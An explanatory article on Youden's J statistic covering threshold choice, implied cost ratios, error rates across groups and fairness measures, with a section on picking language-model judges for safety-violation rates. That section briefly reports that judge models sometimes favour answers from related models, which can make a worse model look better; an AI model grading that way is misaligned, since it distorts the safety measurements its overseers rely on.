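# Youden's J statistic as a way to choose decision thresholds, and what the choice does to sensitivity and specificity in different groups

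## Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

Youden's J statistic measures how well a yes-or-no test separates people who have a condition from people who do not. It equals the test's sensitivity (the share of people with the condition who test positive) plus its specificity (the share of people without it who test negative), minus one. A test that does no better than a coin toss has a J of 0, and a perfect test has a J of 1. W. J. Youden proposed the index in 1950 to rate diagnostic tests.

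Researchers also use J to choose a threshold, or cut-off, which is the score at or above which a case counts as positive. The J threshold is the one that gives the largest J in a given set of data. *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026) describes this rule as the most widely used of those based directly on the ROC curve, the standard plot of a test's error rates at every threshold. The J threshold can differ between men and women, between age bands and between ethnic groups, so a single threshold for everybody may miss more cases in one group and raise more false alarms in another.

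### From a score to a decision

Many tests return a number rather than a yes or no. A blood test gives a concentration, and a machine-learning model typically gives a number between 0 and 1. If everyone with the condition scored higher than everyone without it, a threshold between the two groups would classify everyone correctly. In practice, the two sets of scores virtually always overlap, as Altman and Bland (1994) point out in *Diagnostic tests 3*, a short statistical note for doctors. Wherever the threshold is set, some people with the condition score below it (misses, or false negatives) and some people without it score above it (false alarms, or false positives).

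Applying a threshold to a score also discards information. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, note that two patients with almost the same risk can fall on opposite sides of a threshold and get different treatment, while everyone on one side is treated as if their risks were equal. Sometimes it is better not to use a threshold. For instance, a couple having trouble conceiving can do more with an estimate of their chance of pregnancy than with the label "low". This is harder in emergency medicine, where staff have to sort patients quickly. Even a surgeon who has discussed a 30% risk with a patient at length must still either operate or not, so someone eventually applies a threshold, even if nobody writes it down.

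### The four-cell table

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 100 have a condition, and a test for it has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% at the threshold in use.

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (score at or above the threshold) | 80 true positives | 90 false alarms | 170 |
| Negative (score below it) | 20 misses | 810 true negatives | 830 |
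| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The columns give a sensitivity of 80 out of 100 and a specificity of 810 out of 900, so J is 0.80 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.70. *One Curve, Different Weights* (Baranovski, 2026) uses an equivalent definition, the share of cases above the threshold minus the share of non-cases above it, which here is 80% minus 10%. The 10% is the false positive rate, which is always one minus the specificity.

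The rows give the predictive values, which are the probabilities that a positive or negative result is correct. Of the 170 people who test positive, 80 have the condition, so the positive predictive value is 47%. Of the 830 who test negative, 810 do not have it, so the negative predictive value is 98%. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, regard the predictive values as more relevant in the clinic. Predictive values start from the test result, while sensitivity and specificity start from the patient's true state, which the doctor does not yet know.

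More than half of the positives are wrong, even though only one healthy person in ten gets a false alarm, because of the condition's prevalence, the share of the population that has it. At a prevalence of 10% there are nine healthy people for every case, so even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms. If the same test, with the same two rates, is used in a specialist clinic where half of the 1,000 patients have the condition, it produces 400 true positives and 50 false alarms, and 89% of positives are right. In a screening programme of 1,000 people where 1% have it, there are 8 true positives and 99 false alarms, and 7% of positives are right. J is 0.70 in all three settings because the two rates are the same.

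Real tests show the same effect. Altman and Bland (1994), in *Diagnostic tests 2*, describe a liver scan whose positive results were right 88% of the time in a study where three quarters of the patients had abnormal livers. They calculate that this figure would drop to 45% if only a quarter did. The textbook chapter *Binary diagnostic tests* uses mammogram results from the Million Women Study, a British cohort. Among 122,355 women aged 50 to 64, 726 were diagnosed with breast cancer within a year. The mammogram had been positive for 629 of them, and also for 3,885 women without cancer. Sensitivity was 86.6%, specificity 96.8% and J 0.83. Both J and specificity were well above those in the invented example, yet only about one in seven women with a positive mammogram had cancer.

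### Moving the threshold

The four cells describe a test at one threshold, and a different threshold gives different counts. Wynants and colleagues show this with ADNEX, a model that estimates, before surgery, the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The first four columns below are theirs, and J is calculated from the rounded rates.

| Threshold (estimated risk) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | J |
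|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 98% | 61% | 64% | 0.59 |
| 10% | 97% | 70% | 69% | 0.67 |
| 20% | 93% | 80% | 76% | 0.73 |
| 31% | 88% | 85% | 80% | 0.73 |
| 41% | 83% | 88% | 83% | 0.71 |
| 50% | 76% | 90% | 85% | 0.66 |

Lowering the threshold from 50% to 6% cuts misses from 24 to 2 in every 100 cancers, but raises false alarms from 10 to 39 in every 100 benign tumours. No row has both fewer misses and fewer false alarms than another. With a given score, missing fewer cases means accepting more false alarms, so reducing both requires a better score.

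In the middle of the table, J barely changes between thresholds of 20% and 41%, although the first misses 7 cancers in 100 and the second misses 17. The threshold a hospital should choose depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than an unnecessary operation, which is called the cost ratio. Using rough figures for death and severe illness, Wynants and colleagues estimate that the benefit of catching a cancer is 16 times the harm of a false alarm. This gives a threshold of 6%, which has the lowest J of the six in the table.

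Sensitivity and specificity depend on who takes the test as well as on the threshold, so they are not fixed properties of the test. Van Calster and colleagues report ADNEX's results for 894 women in a later study, again at a threshold of 10%. There were 414 true positives, 20 misses, 164 false alarms and 296 true negatives. Sensitivity was therefore 95% and specificity 64%, against 97% and 70% in the table above. Chance could account for part of the difference, since only 460 of these women had benign tumours.

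### Ranking and calibration

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis, with one point for each threshold. The curve runs from the bottom left corner, where nobody tests positive, to the top right, where everybody does. A test that does no better than chance gives a straight diagonal line between these corners. J at any threshold is the height of its point above that diagonal, so the J threshold is where the curve is highest above it.

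The area under the curve, or AUC, is the usual summary of the whole plot. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. Suppose three patients with the condition score 9, 7 and 4, and three without it score 6, 3 and 2. The patient with the condition scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A useless test has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

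AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues observe that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below any sensible threshold for surgery. The divided scores would not be calibrated. A risk score is calibrated when the predicted risks match what happens, so that one in ten people with a score of 10% has the condition.

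Two models can rank patients about equally well but select very different numbers of them at the same threshold. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a comparison of two models of ten-year heart disease risk on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. The AUCs were 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional threshold of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while QRISK2-2011 would have selected 110. The same can happen within a single model if its scores are too high for one group of patients and too low for another.

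### Error rates by group

The 1,000 people in the four-cell table need not be alike. They could be two groups of 500, each with 50 cases and the same threshold. The totals below are the same as in the first table.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Misses | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| False alarms | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| True negatives | 378 | 432 | 810 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% | 80% |
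| Specificity | 84% | 96% | 90% |
| J | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Positive predictive value | 38% | 66% | 47% |

The overall figures of 80% and 90% describe neither group. Group B has three times as many misses as group A, and group A has four times as many false alarms as group B. The test may still be equally good at telling cases from non-cases in both groups. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, explain that two groups with the same AUC will differ in both rates at a shared threshold if one group's scores are higher overall. The invented numbers fit that pattern. With bell-shaped scores of equal spread, both groups would have an AUC of about 0.95, and group A's scores would be three quarters of a standard deviation higher.

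To compare groups, researchers often reduce such a table to one number. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced a criterion called equalized odds, which a yes-or-no prediction meets when every group has the same sensitivity and the same false positive rate. The equalized odds gap measures how far a test falls short of this criterion. It is the difference between groups in sensitivity or in false positive rate, whichever is larger. With more than two groups, each difference is the highest group's rate minus the lowest group's. Fairlearn, a Python package, defines the gap this way. The equalized odds function in yardstick, an R package, uses specificity instead of the false positive rate, which gives the same result. In the example, the sensitivities differ by 0.20 and the false positive rates by 0.12, so the gap is 0.20.

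Published gaps can be calculated in different ways. The Alan Turing Institute's *Average Odds Difference* averages the two differences, which would give 0.16 for the same table. The larger-difference version does not show which group is worse off, or whether the problem is misses or false alarms. A gap of zero does not prove that a test is good, because, as Hardt and colleagues note, a rule that gives everybody the same answer also satisfies equalized odds. Small samples inflate the gap. Lotfinia and colleagues point out that the best and worst groups will differ somewhat even if the test works equally well in all of them, since each rate comes from a finite number of patients.

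### One threshold or several

A shared threshold applies to every group, however it was chosen. A pooled J threshold is a shared threshold chosen by maximising J on all the groups together. The main question is how a pooled J threshold affects each group's misses and false alarms, and whether another choice would serve the groups better.

*Sex-Equitable Machine Learning Prediction of Ankle Reinjury* describes a model that predicts reinjury in people with chronic ankle instability, based on two years of follow-up. The model ranked risk about equally well among men and among women, with an overall AUC of 0.807. With a single J threshold, the equalized odds gap between the sexes was 0.384. Separate thresholds for men and women reduced it to 0.164 without retraining the model. These figures come from a single cohort, and nobody had yet tested the thresholds on patients from elsewhere.

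A group J threshold is found by maximising J within one group and is applied only to that group. Hardt and colleagues instead set group thresholds to make the error rates equal across groups. Another approach is to use one threshold for everyone, derived from the cost ratio and applied to a calibrated risk, as with the 6% threshold for ovarian tumours. Bujang (2026), in *Guidelines for setting cut-off scores in AUC (AUC-GUIDE)*, considers J particularly appropriate when misses and false alarms matter equally, but Van Calster and colleagues argue, in effect, that in medicine they almost never do. Using a separate J threshold for each group does not address that objection.

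## What Youden's J measures and what maximising it assumes

### Tornado forecasts and cancer tests

The formula for J appeared in print 66 years before Youden's paper, in an argument about the weather. In July 1884 John Park Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, reported that more than 96% of his tornado forecasts for that spring had come true. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, go back over the dispute that followed. Finley's forecasts came out like this:

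| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley forecast none | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right on 2,708 of 2,803 occasions. But there were only 51 tornadoes, so always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right on 2,752 occasions, or 98.2%. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce responded with a short note in *Science*, *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*. He took the share of tornadoes that Finley had forecast, 28 out of 51, and subtracted the share of tornado-free occasions on which Finley had forecast one, 72 out of 2,752, which gives 0.55 − 0.03 = 0.52. In medical terms this is sensitivity minus the false positive rate, which is J, and always forecasting "no tornado" gives a J of 0.

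Ebert and Milne interpret J as the forecaster's success beyond luck, as a fraction of what a perfect forecaster would achieve beyond luck. If Finley had scattered his 100 tornado forecasts at random, he would have hit about 1.8 tornadoes by luck, so skill accounts for about 26.2 of his 28 hits. A perfect forecaster would have made 51 tornado forecasts and hit all 51, with luck accounting for 0.9 and skill for the other 50.1. Dividing 26.2 by 50.1 gives 0.52 again. J can vary a lot between small batches of forecasts. Beh (2024), in *Looking Into the i of the Storm*, calculates 0.77 for Finley's April forecasts alone, when he correctly forecast 11 of 14 tornadoes.

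The first objection came in 1885, when the mathematician M. H. Doolittle complained that Peirce's measure gives very little weight to the share of forecasts that come true. Of Finley's 100 tornado forecasts, 72 were wrong, but they barely lower J because they are divided by the 2,752 occasions without a tornado. The mammogram figures showed the same gap between J and the positive predictive value. Ebert and Milne still think Peirce's is the only skill score in the literature that suits rare and severe events, partly because failing to forecast a tornado is usually far worse than forecasting one that never comes.

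Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, quotes two properties that Youden claimed for J in his 1950 paper in *Cancer*. Youden correctly claimed that J does not depend on the relative sizes of the diseased and healthy groups, which is why the test in the four-cell table kept the same J at three different prevalences. He also claimed that the index "assumes false positives to be as undesirable as false negatives", which is true only in a special sense that the cost calculation below explains.

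S. W. Greenhouse and J. Cornfield criticised the index in the same journal later that year. According to Cooper, Saracci and Cole (1979), in *Describing the validity of carcinogen screening tests*, they argued that a test has no single J, because J changes with the cut-off, and that J gives sensitivity and specificity equal influence, which test users generally do not want. Cooper and colleagues add that any single index hides information, and that with only two numbers to report there is little reason to merge them.

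Greenhouse himself preferred to hold one error rate fixed and compare the other. In *The Development and Evaluation Of Cancer Diagnostic Tests* (Dunn and Greenhouse, 1953), he and a colleague at the US Public Health Service reasoned that a cancer screening programme could tolerate at most 5% false positives and 10% false negatives. They used a blood test called the Huggins iodoacetate index, in which low readings point to cancer, to show how the error rates change with the cut-off. The table below gives their figures, with J added in the last column.

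| Cut-off | False positives | Misses | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 5% | 55% | 0.40 |
| 5.9 | 10% | 43% | 0.47 |
| 6.8 | 20% | 24% | 0.56 |
| 7.8 | 40% | 17% | 0.43 |
| 8.6 | 60% | 9% | 0.31 |

J is largest at a cut-off of 6.8, where one healthy person in five gets a false alarm, four times the false positive limit. At 5.3 the test meets that limit but misses more than half of the cancers. So no cut-off makes this test good enough for screening, and maximising J only picks the best of the inadequate cut-offs by one standard.

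### What the number does and does not distinguish

J ranges from −1 to 1. A negative value means people without the condition test positive more often than people with it, and swapping the labels "positive" and "negative" changes a J of −0.3 to 0.3.

Machine-learning researchers more often report balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Either measure can be calculated from the other, because J = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1. The test in the four-cell table has a J of 0.70, so its balanced accuracy is 85%. Balanced accuracy is the share of people a test would classify correctly if half of them had the condition. The threshold that maximises J would therefore make the fewest errors in such a population, whatever share of the real population has the condition.

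Tests with very different sensitivity and specificity can have the same J. *Binary diagnostic tests* gives the example of one test with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and another with 0.7 and 0.9. Both have a J of 0.6. Among 1,000 people of whom 500 have the condition, each test makes 200 errors. If only 100 have it, the more sensitive test makes 10 misses and 270 false alarms, and the more specific one makes 30 misses and 90 false alarms. The more sensitive test therefore catches 20 more cases but raises 180 more false alarms, or nine for each extra case. Ranking the two tests as equal because they have the same J means treating one missed case as being as bad as nine false alarms at this prevalence.

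### Where J peaks

To find the J threshold on a continuous score, write f₁(t) for the density of cases at score t, meaning how closely cases crowd around that score, and f₀(t) for the density of non-cases. Each density describes its own group, so the total area under each curve is 1. Santos, Felgueiras and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy Measures for Binary Classification Based on a Quantitative Variable*, write J as the difference between two cumulative shares:

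J(t) = F₀(t) − F₁(t)

Here F₀(t) is the share of non-cases who score below t, which is the specificity, and F₁(t) is the share of cases who score below t, which is the miss rate.

Now raise the threshold by a tiny amount, dt. The people whose scores lie in that narrow strip switch from positive to negative. Specificity rises by f₀(t) × dt and sensitivity falls by f₁(t) × dt, so J changes at the rate

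dJ/dt = f₀(t) − f₁(t)

Raising the threshold increases J while the density of non-cases there, f₀, is higher than the density of cases, f₁, and reduces J once f₁ is higher. J peaks where the two densities are equal, so a person with exactly that score is as typical of the cases as of the non-cases. The likelihood ratio, f₁/f₀, is 1 at this threshold.

The ROC curve leads to the same answer. Lowering the threshold through the strip moves the point on the curve up by f₁ × dt and right by f₀ × dt, so the curve's slope there is f₁/f₀. The diagonal has a slope of 1. Starting from the bottom left corner, the curve moves away from the diagonal while its slope is above 1 and back towards it once its slope is below 1, so the gap is widest where the slope is 1.

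If the density curves cross more than once, J does not peak at every crossing. Suppose scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for non-cases, and a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 for cases. The densities cross at 1.24, where J has its maximum of 0.54, and at −2.57, where nearly everyone tests positive and J has its minimum, just below zero. With real data, the densities are only estimates and J is often almost flat near its peak, so the J threshold can vary considerably from sample to sample.

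Prevalence plays no part in this argument, but it returns as soon as the score is a calibrated risk. If P is the prevalence, Bayes' theorem gives the risk of someone with score t:

risk = P × f₁(t) / [P × f₁(t) + (1 − P) × f₀(t)]

At the J threshold f₁ and f₀ are equal, so they cancel and the risk equals the prevalence, P. On a calibrated scale, the J threshold is therefore P itself. A clinic that uses this threshold classifies everyone with an above-average risk as positive. Where 30% of patients have the condition, that means everyone with a risk over 30%, and in a screening programme where 1% have it, everyone with a risk over 1%.

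This holds only if the scores are calibrated, and the ADNEX figures for ovarian tumours show what happens when they aren't. The predictive values in that table imply that about 41% of the tumours were malignant, yet J was highest at thresholds of 20% and 31%. Raising the threshold from 20% to 31% lowered sensitivity and raised specificity by five percentage points each. Because the two changes were equal, the cancer rate among women between the thresholds was also about 41%, although the model predicted risks of 20% to 31% for them. Rounding means the true rate could be anywhere from about a third to a half, but even a third is higher than the model predicted.

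### The hidden cost ratio

Choosing a threshold by its consequences requires a cost for each kind of error. Let C_FN be the cost of a miss and C_FP the cost of a false alarm, each compared with a correct result. The average cost per person tested is

C_FN × P × (1 − sensitivity) + C_FP × (1 − P) × (1 − specificity)

Maximising J is the same as minimising (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − specificity), which counts the two error rates equally. The cost formula also counts them equally if C_FN × P is the same as C_FP × (1 − P). It then equals that shared amount times (1 − J), and the J threshold is also the cheapest one. Rearranging the condition gives

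C_FN / C_FP = (1 − P) / P

Anyone who maximises J is acting as if a miss were (1 − P)/P times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio depends only on P, the prevalence of the condition.

| Prevalence | Misses treated as this many times worse than false alarms |
|---|---|
| 75% | 0.33 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 25% | 3 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 1% | 99 |

For Finley's tornadoes the ratio is 54. For the ovarian tumours it is about 1.4, against the 16 that Wynants and colleagues estimated.

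Youden's claim that the index treats false positives and false negatives as equally undesirable is therefore true of error rates, but usually not of the number of people misclassified. A fall of one percentage point in sensitivity lowers J as much as the same fall in specificity. At a prevalence of 10%, however, one point of sensitivity is one person in every 1,000 tested, while one point of specificity is nine. Bujang's guidelines recommend J when misses and false alarms matter equally, but this advice fits only when half of the people tested have the condition.

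The strip argument also gives the best threshold for any other cost ratio. Raising the threshold stops helping when the extra misses do as much harm as the avoided false alarms would have done, which happens where f₁/f₀ = (C_FP / C_FN) × (1 − P) / P. Smits gives an equivalent formula for the slope of the ROC curve. On a calibrated risk scale, the prevalence cancels out because each person's risk already takes it into account, so the best threshold is C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN) whatever the prevalence. If misses are 16 times as bad as false alarms, the threshold is 1/17, or about 6%, which is the threshold Wynants and colleagues derived for ovarian tumours.

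Smits illustrates the problem with an invented test and two invented groups of 120 people, in which the prevalence is 25% and 75%. The test has three possible thresholds, and sensitivity and specificity at each are the same in both groups. At the lowest threshold the counts are as follows:

| | 25% prevalence | 75% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 24 | 72 |
| Misses | 6 | 18 |
| False alarms | 54 | 18 |
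| True negatives | 36 | 12 |

Both columns give a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 40% and a J of 0.20, but the first group has 60 errors and the second has 36. Smits then assumed that the decision maker considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad, and rated all three thresholds with a weighted kappa, an index of agreement between test and diagnosis that weights the two errors by their stated relative seriousness. The highest threshold was best at 25% prevalence and the middle one at 75%, but J was largest at the middle threshold in both groups. To justify choosing the middle threshold, the decision maker would have to consider one miss as bad as three false alarms in the first group, and one false alarm as bad as three misses in the second.

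Smits doubts that anyone weighs errors like that. An oncologist, for example, would hardly judge a missed lung cancer differently in men than in women because the disease is more common in men. Smits also argues that the cost ratio need not be exact, and that a rough view of which error matters more is enough to do better than using J by default. If a test is at an early stage and nobody knows the costs, it does not need a cut-off yet, and the AUC can describe how promising it is.

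Smits defends J in some settings. Where few people have the condition, a health service normally uses a screening test, and a positive result only sends someone to a doctor. High sensitivity is then worth many false alarms, and maximising J favours it. Where the condition is common, a positive result may lead to an invasive procedure, so specificity matters more, and maximising J favours that too. This is a reasonable argument for the direction of the weighting, but it does little to justify the size. Maximising J treats a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm when a condition affects 1% of people, and 19 times as bad when it affects 5%, but prevalence alone doesn't justify those ratios. The direction can also be wrong. About two in five of the ovarian tumours were malignant, so by Smits's argument the two errors should count almost equally, but missing a cancer was still far worse than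 operating on a benign tumour.

### Other rules for choosing a threshold

J is one of many methods for choosing a threshold. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, a 2024 review, calls it the best known but finds no single standard method. The table below applies several rules to the bell-shaped scores described above, which have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for non-cases, and a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 for cases. Santos and colleagues include this pair of distributions in their simulations. The last two columns assume 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the condition.

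| Rule | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest J | 1.24 | 65% | 89% | 35 | 97 |
| Nearest to the ROC corner | 0.89 | 71% | 81% | 29 | 167 |
| Equal sensitivity and specificity | 0.67 | 75% | 75% | 25 | 227 |
| Sensitivity fixed at 90% | −0.56 | 90% | 29% | 10 | 642 |
| Largest F1 | 2.0 | 50% | 98% | 50 | 20 |
| Stated costs, miss = false alarm | 2.41 | 42% | 99% | 58 | 7 |
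| Stated costs, miss = 16 false alarms | 0.78 | 73% | 78% | 27 | 196 |

The scores are identical in every row, and the number of misses still ranges from 10 to 58.

The nearest-corner rule picks the point on the ROC curve closest to the top left corner, where a perfect test would be, while maximising J picks the point farthest above the chance line. Distance to the corner depends on the squares of the two error rates, so the curve's slope at the nearest point equals the false positive rate divided by the miss rate. At the J threshold the slope is 1. The two rules therefore agree when the error rates at the J threshold are equal, as they are when cases and non-cases have bell-shaped scores with the same spread. Otherwise, squaring gives more weight to the larger error, so the nearest-corner threshold makes the two error rates more equal. In the table, it catches six more cases than the J threshold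 and raises 70 more false alarms.

The nearest-corner rule also implies a cost ratio. It is J's ratio multiplied by the miss rate over the false positive rate, which makes it about 14 in this example, compared with 9 for J. Switching to a better test could therefore change the ratio even if the prevalence, the patients and the consequences of errors stayed the same. This gives J some advantage, since its implied ratio depends only on prevalence.

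The choice of rule also changes the cut-off in real data. *Using ROC Curves to Choose Minimally Important Change Thresholds* uses results from a British back pain trial to look for the smallest improvement that matters to patients. On a 24-point disability scale, the nearest-corner rule, which is based on sums of squares, gave a cut-off of five points, and two other ROC-based rules gave four and three.

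F1, which is popular in machine learning, is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value, or 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false alarms + misses). It leaves out true negatives, so the threshold that maximises F1 changes with prevalence. In the example, that threshold is 2.0 at 10% prevalence and 0.85 at 50%. F1 accounts for forecasts that do not come true, which addresses Doolittle's objection, but its trade-off between errors is no easier to justify than J's.

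Fixing sensitivity makes the aim of the threshold more explicit. *Choosing the most appropriate cut-point for continuous variables* recommends high sensitivity for dangerous or fast-growing diseases, as in colorectal cancer screening, and high specificity where treatment itself is risky. A hospital that fixes sensitivity at 90% knows that it will miss one case in ten, but it does not know in advance how many false alarms it will raise (642 in the table). A threshold can instead be set by stating how bad each kind of error is, which takes both into account. Minimising the total number of errors, one of five rules compared for mental health questionnaires in *Evaluating cutpoints for the MHI-5 and MCS using the GHQ-12*, is the special case in which both kinds count equally. When a condition is rare, this rule leads to very high thresholds, and in the table it misses more than half of the cases.

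### Rating language models that act as judges

J has a newer use in which the hidden cost ratio matters less. Developers of large language models want to know how often each model does something, such as break a safety policy, and they often use a second language model, called a judge, to label the answers. Like any test, the judge makes mistakes. In *Balanced Accuracy*, a paper mostly by researchers at Meta, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) ask which judge a developer should pick to compare models.

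If the true rate of violations is x, the judge flags violations at its sensitivity and innocent answers at its false positive rate. The measured rate is

sensitivity × x + false positive rate × (1 − x) = false positive rate + J × x

A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 has a false positive rate of 0.2 and a J of 0.7. If a model breaks the policy in 10% of its answers, its measured rate is 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 27%, and if it does so in 20%, its measured rate is 34%. Both measured rates are far too high, and the gap between them is 7 points instead of 10, but the order is right. The judge multiplies every true difference by J, so with a J of 0 every model would get the same measured rate. A developer who knows both of the judge's error rates can recover the true rate by subtracting 0.2 from the measured rate and dividing by 0.7.

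Collot and colleagues recommend choosing judges by balanced accuracy, which ranks them exactly as J does. In one of their cases, 8.3% of 1,000 labelled answers were violations. One judge had a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.85, and the other had 0.57 and 0.92. The second judge had higher accuracy and F1, but the first had a higher J (0.61 against 0.49). They also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges, each of which had to rank five models. Picking the judge with the highest balanced accuracy gave the best ranker 75% of the time, against 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. However, the simulated judges' sensitivities and false positive rates were random numbers between 0 and 1, so about half of the judges were worse than chance, which is rare among a developer's real candidates.

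J also leaves out sampling noise, which depends on the measured violation rates as well as the difference between them. In another of the paper's cases, judge A has a sensitivity of 0.25 and a specificity of 0.975, and judge B has 0.20 and 1.00. J is 0.225 for A and 0.20 for B, so Collot and colleagues prefer A. Suppose each judge labels 1,000 answers from a model with a true violation rate of 10% and 1,000 from one with 20%. The expected gap is about 2.1 standard errors with judge A and 2.6 with judge B, because B has no false alarms adding noise. B is therefore more likely to rank the two models correctly. J is a good guide to how much a judge shrinks differences between models, but when violations are rare, a highly specific judge with a lower J can be the better choice.

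The formula also requires a judge to have the same error rates on every model. Collot and colleagues list this as a limitation, since judges sometimes favour answers from models related to themselves. Suppose the judge above still catches 90% of violations by the 10% model but only half of those by the 20% model, with the same false positive rate for both. The measured rates are then 27% and 26%, so the worse model appears slightly better.

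## Why the J threshold differs between groups

The J threshold is the score that is equally common among cases and among non-cases, so it moves whenever the scores of either move. Both cases and non-cases may score higher in one group, or the test may separate them less well in one group. If the score is a calibrated risk, a difference in prevalence alone makes the thresholds differ. These causes call for different responses, but comparing the J thresholds is not enough to identify which one applies.

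The examples below use invented scores to isolate one cause at a time. In each example, scores for cases and for non-cases are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. In group A, the reference group, non-cases average 0 and cases average 2. The two curves cross halfway between these averages, so group A's J threshold is 1.0. At that threshold, sensitivity and specificity are both 84% and J is 0.68. The group's AUC is 0.92.

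### When one group scores higher

In group B everyone scores half a point higher than their counterpart in group A, so non-cases average 0.5 and cases 2.5. The cause could be a laboratory instrument that reads high or a higher normal level of whatever the test measures. The test ranks cases above non-cases as well as it does in group A, with an AUC of 0.92, but the J threshold is half a point higher, at 1.5.

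If the data contain equal numbers from the two groups, with the same prevalence in each, maximising J on the pooled data gives a threshold of 1.25. If group A supplies 90% of the data, the pooled threshold is about 1.05.

| Threshold | A: sensitivity | A: specificity | A: J | B: sensitivity | B: specificity | B: J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group J thresholds (1.0 and 1.5) | 84% | 84% | 0.68 | 84% | 84% | 0.68 |
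| Pooled, equal group sizes (1.25) | 77% | 89% | 0.67 | 89% | 77% | 0.67 |
| Pooled, A is 90% of the data (1.05) | 83% | 85% | 0.68 | 93% | 71% | 0.64 |

At 1.25, the test misses 23 of every 100 cases in group A and 11 in group B. It gives false alarms for 11 of every 100 non-cases in A and 23 in B. J is 0.67 in both groups because their two error rates are swapped, so a researcher who compared the groups by J alone would conclude that the threshold served them equally well. Overall J doesn't reveal the difference either, since using one threshold for both groups lowers it by only about 0.015. The equalized odds gap of 0.12 does reflect the difference.

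When group A makes up most of the data, the pooled threshold is close to A's own threshold and further from B's. In group B, the test then misses only 7 of every 100 cases but gives a false alarm to 29 of every 100 non-cases. If group B's scores were half a point lower than group A's instead of half a point higher, these rates would swap, and the test would miss 29 of every 100 cases in group B.

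When scores in group B are shifted up by half a point, a shared threshold corresponds to a different risk in each group. If prevalence is 10% in both groups, a score of 1.25 corresponds to a risk of 15% in group A and 6% in group B. The separate thresholds of 1.0 and 1.5 both correspond to a risk of 10%. They also give the two groups the same sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, so it is hard to find a standard by which they are unfair. Subtracting half a point from every score in group B and using a threshold of 1.0 for both groups would have the same effect.

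*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. The paper reports that in data from Broward County, Florida, about 55% of women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with about 65% of men with the same score. Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five, and this two-point difference held across the scale. A judge who applied one cut-off to everybody would therefore hold women to a stricter standard.

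### When the test works less well in one group

Non-cases in group C have the same score distribution as those in group A, averaging 0, but cases average only 1. Perhaps the disease produces milder signs in this group, or the test's developers had few such patients to learn from. The AUC drops to 0.76. The J threshold is 0.5, where sensitivity and specificity are both 69% and J is 0.38.

With equal numbers of people from A and C, the pooled J threshold is 0.79. Specificity is 79% in both groups because their non-cases score alike, but sensitivity is 89% in A and 58% in C, and the equalized odds gap is 0.30. Giving each group its own J threshold halves the gap to 0.15 (84% in A and 69% in C). Choosing thresholds by J can't close the remaining gap, because each group already has the highest J the score allows.

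Giving each group its own J threshold is sure to equalise error rates when the groups share an ROC curve, as A and B do, because the same point is then highest above the diagonal for both. Group C has a different curve. A hospital could raise C's sensitivity to 84% by lowering the group's threshold to 0, but half of C's non-cases would then test positive. The hospital would need a better test to give C both a sensitivity and a specificity of 84%.

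### When the condition is more common in one group

Suppose two groups both have group A's distribution of scores among people with the condition and among people without it, but the prevalence is 5% in one group and 20% in the other. The J threshold on the raw score is 1.0 in both groups. But the J threshold on a calibrated risk, which is what most prediction models aim to report, equals the group's prevalence, so it is 5% in the first group and 20% in the second.

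The table compares these group J thresholds with a single threshold of 10% risk. Misses and false alarms are per 1,000 people in each group.

| Threshold | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | Misses | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% risk for everyone | 5% | 73% | 92% | 13 | 81 | 31% |
| 10% risk for everyone | 20% | 92% | 72% | 16 | 221 | 45% |
| Group J threshold (5% risk) | 5% | 84% | 84% | 8 | 151 | 22% |
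| Group J threshold (20% risk) | 20% | 84% | 84% | 32 | 127 | 57% |

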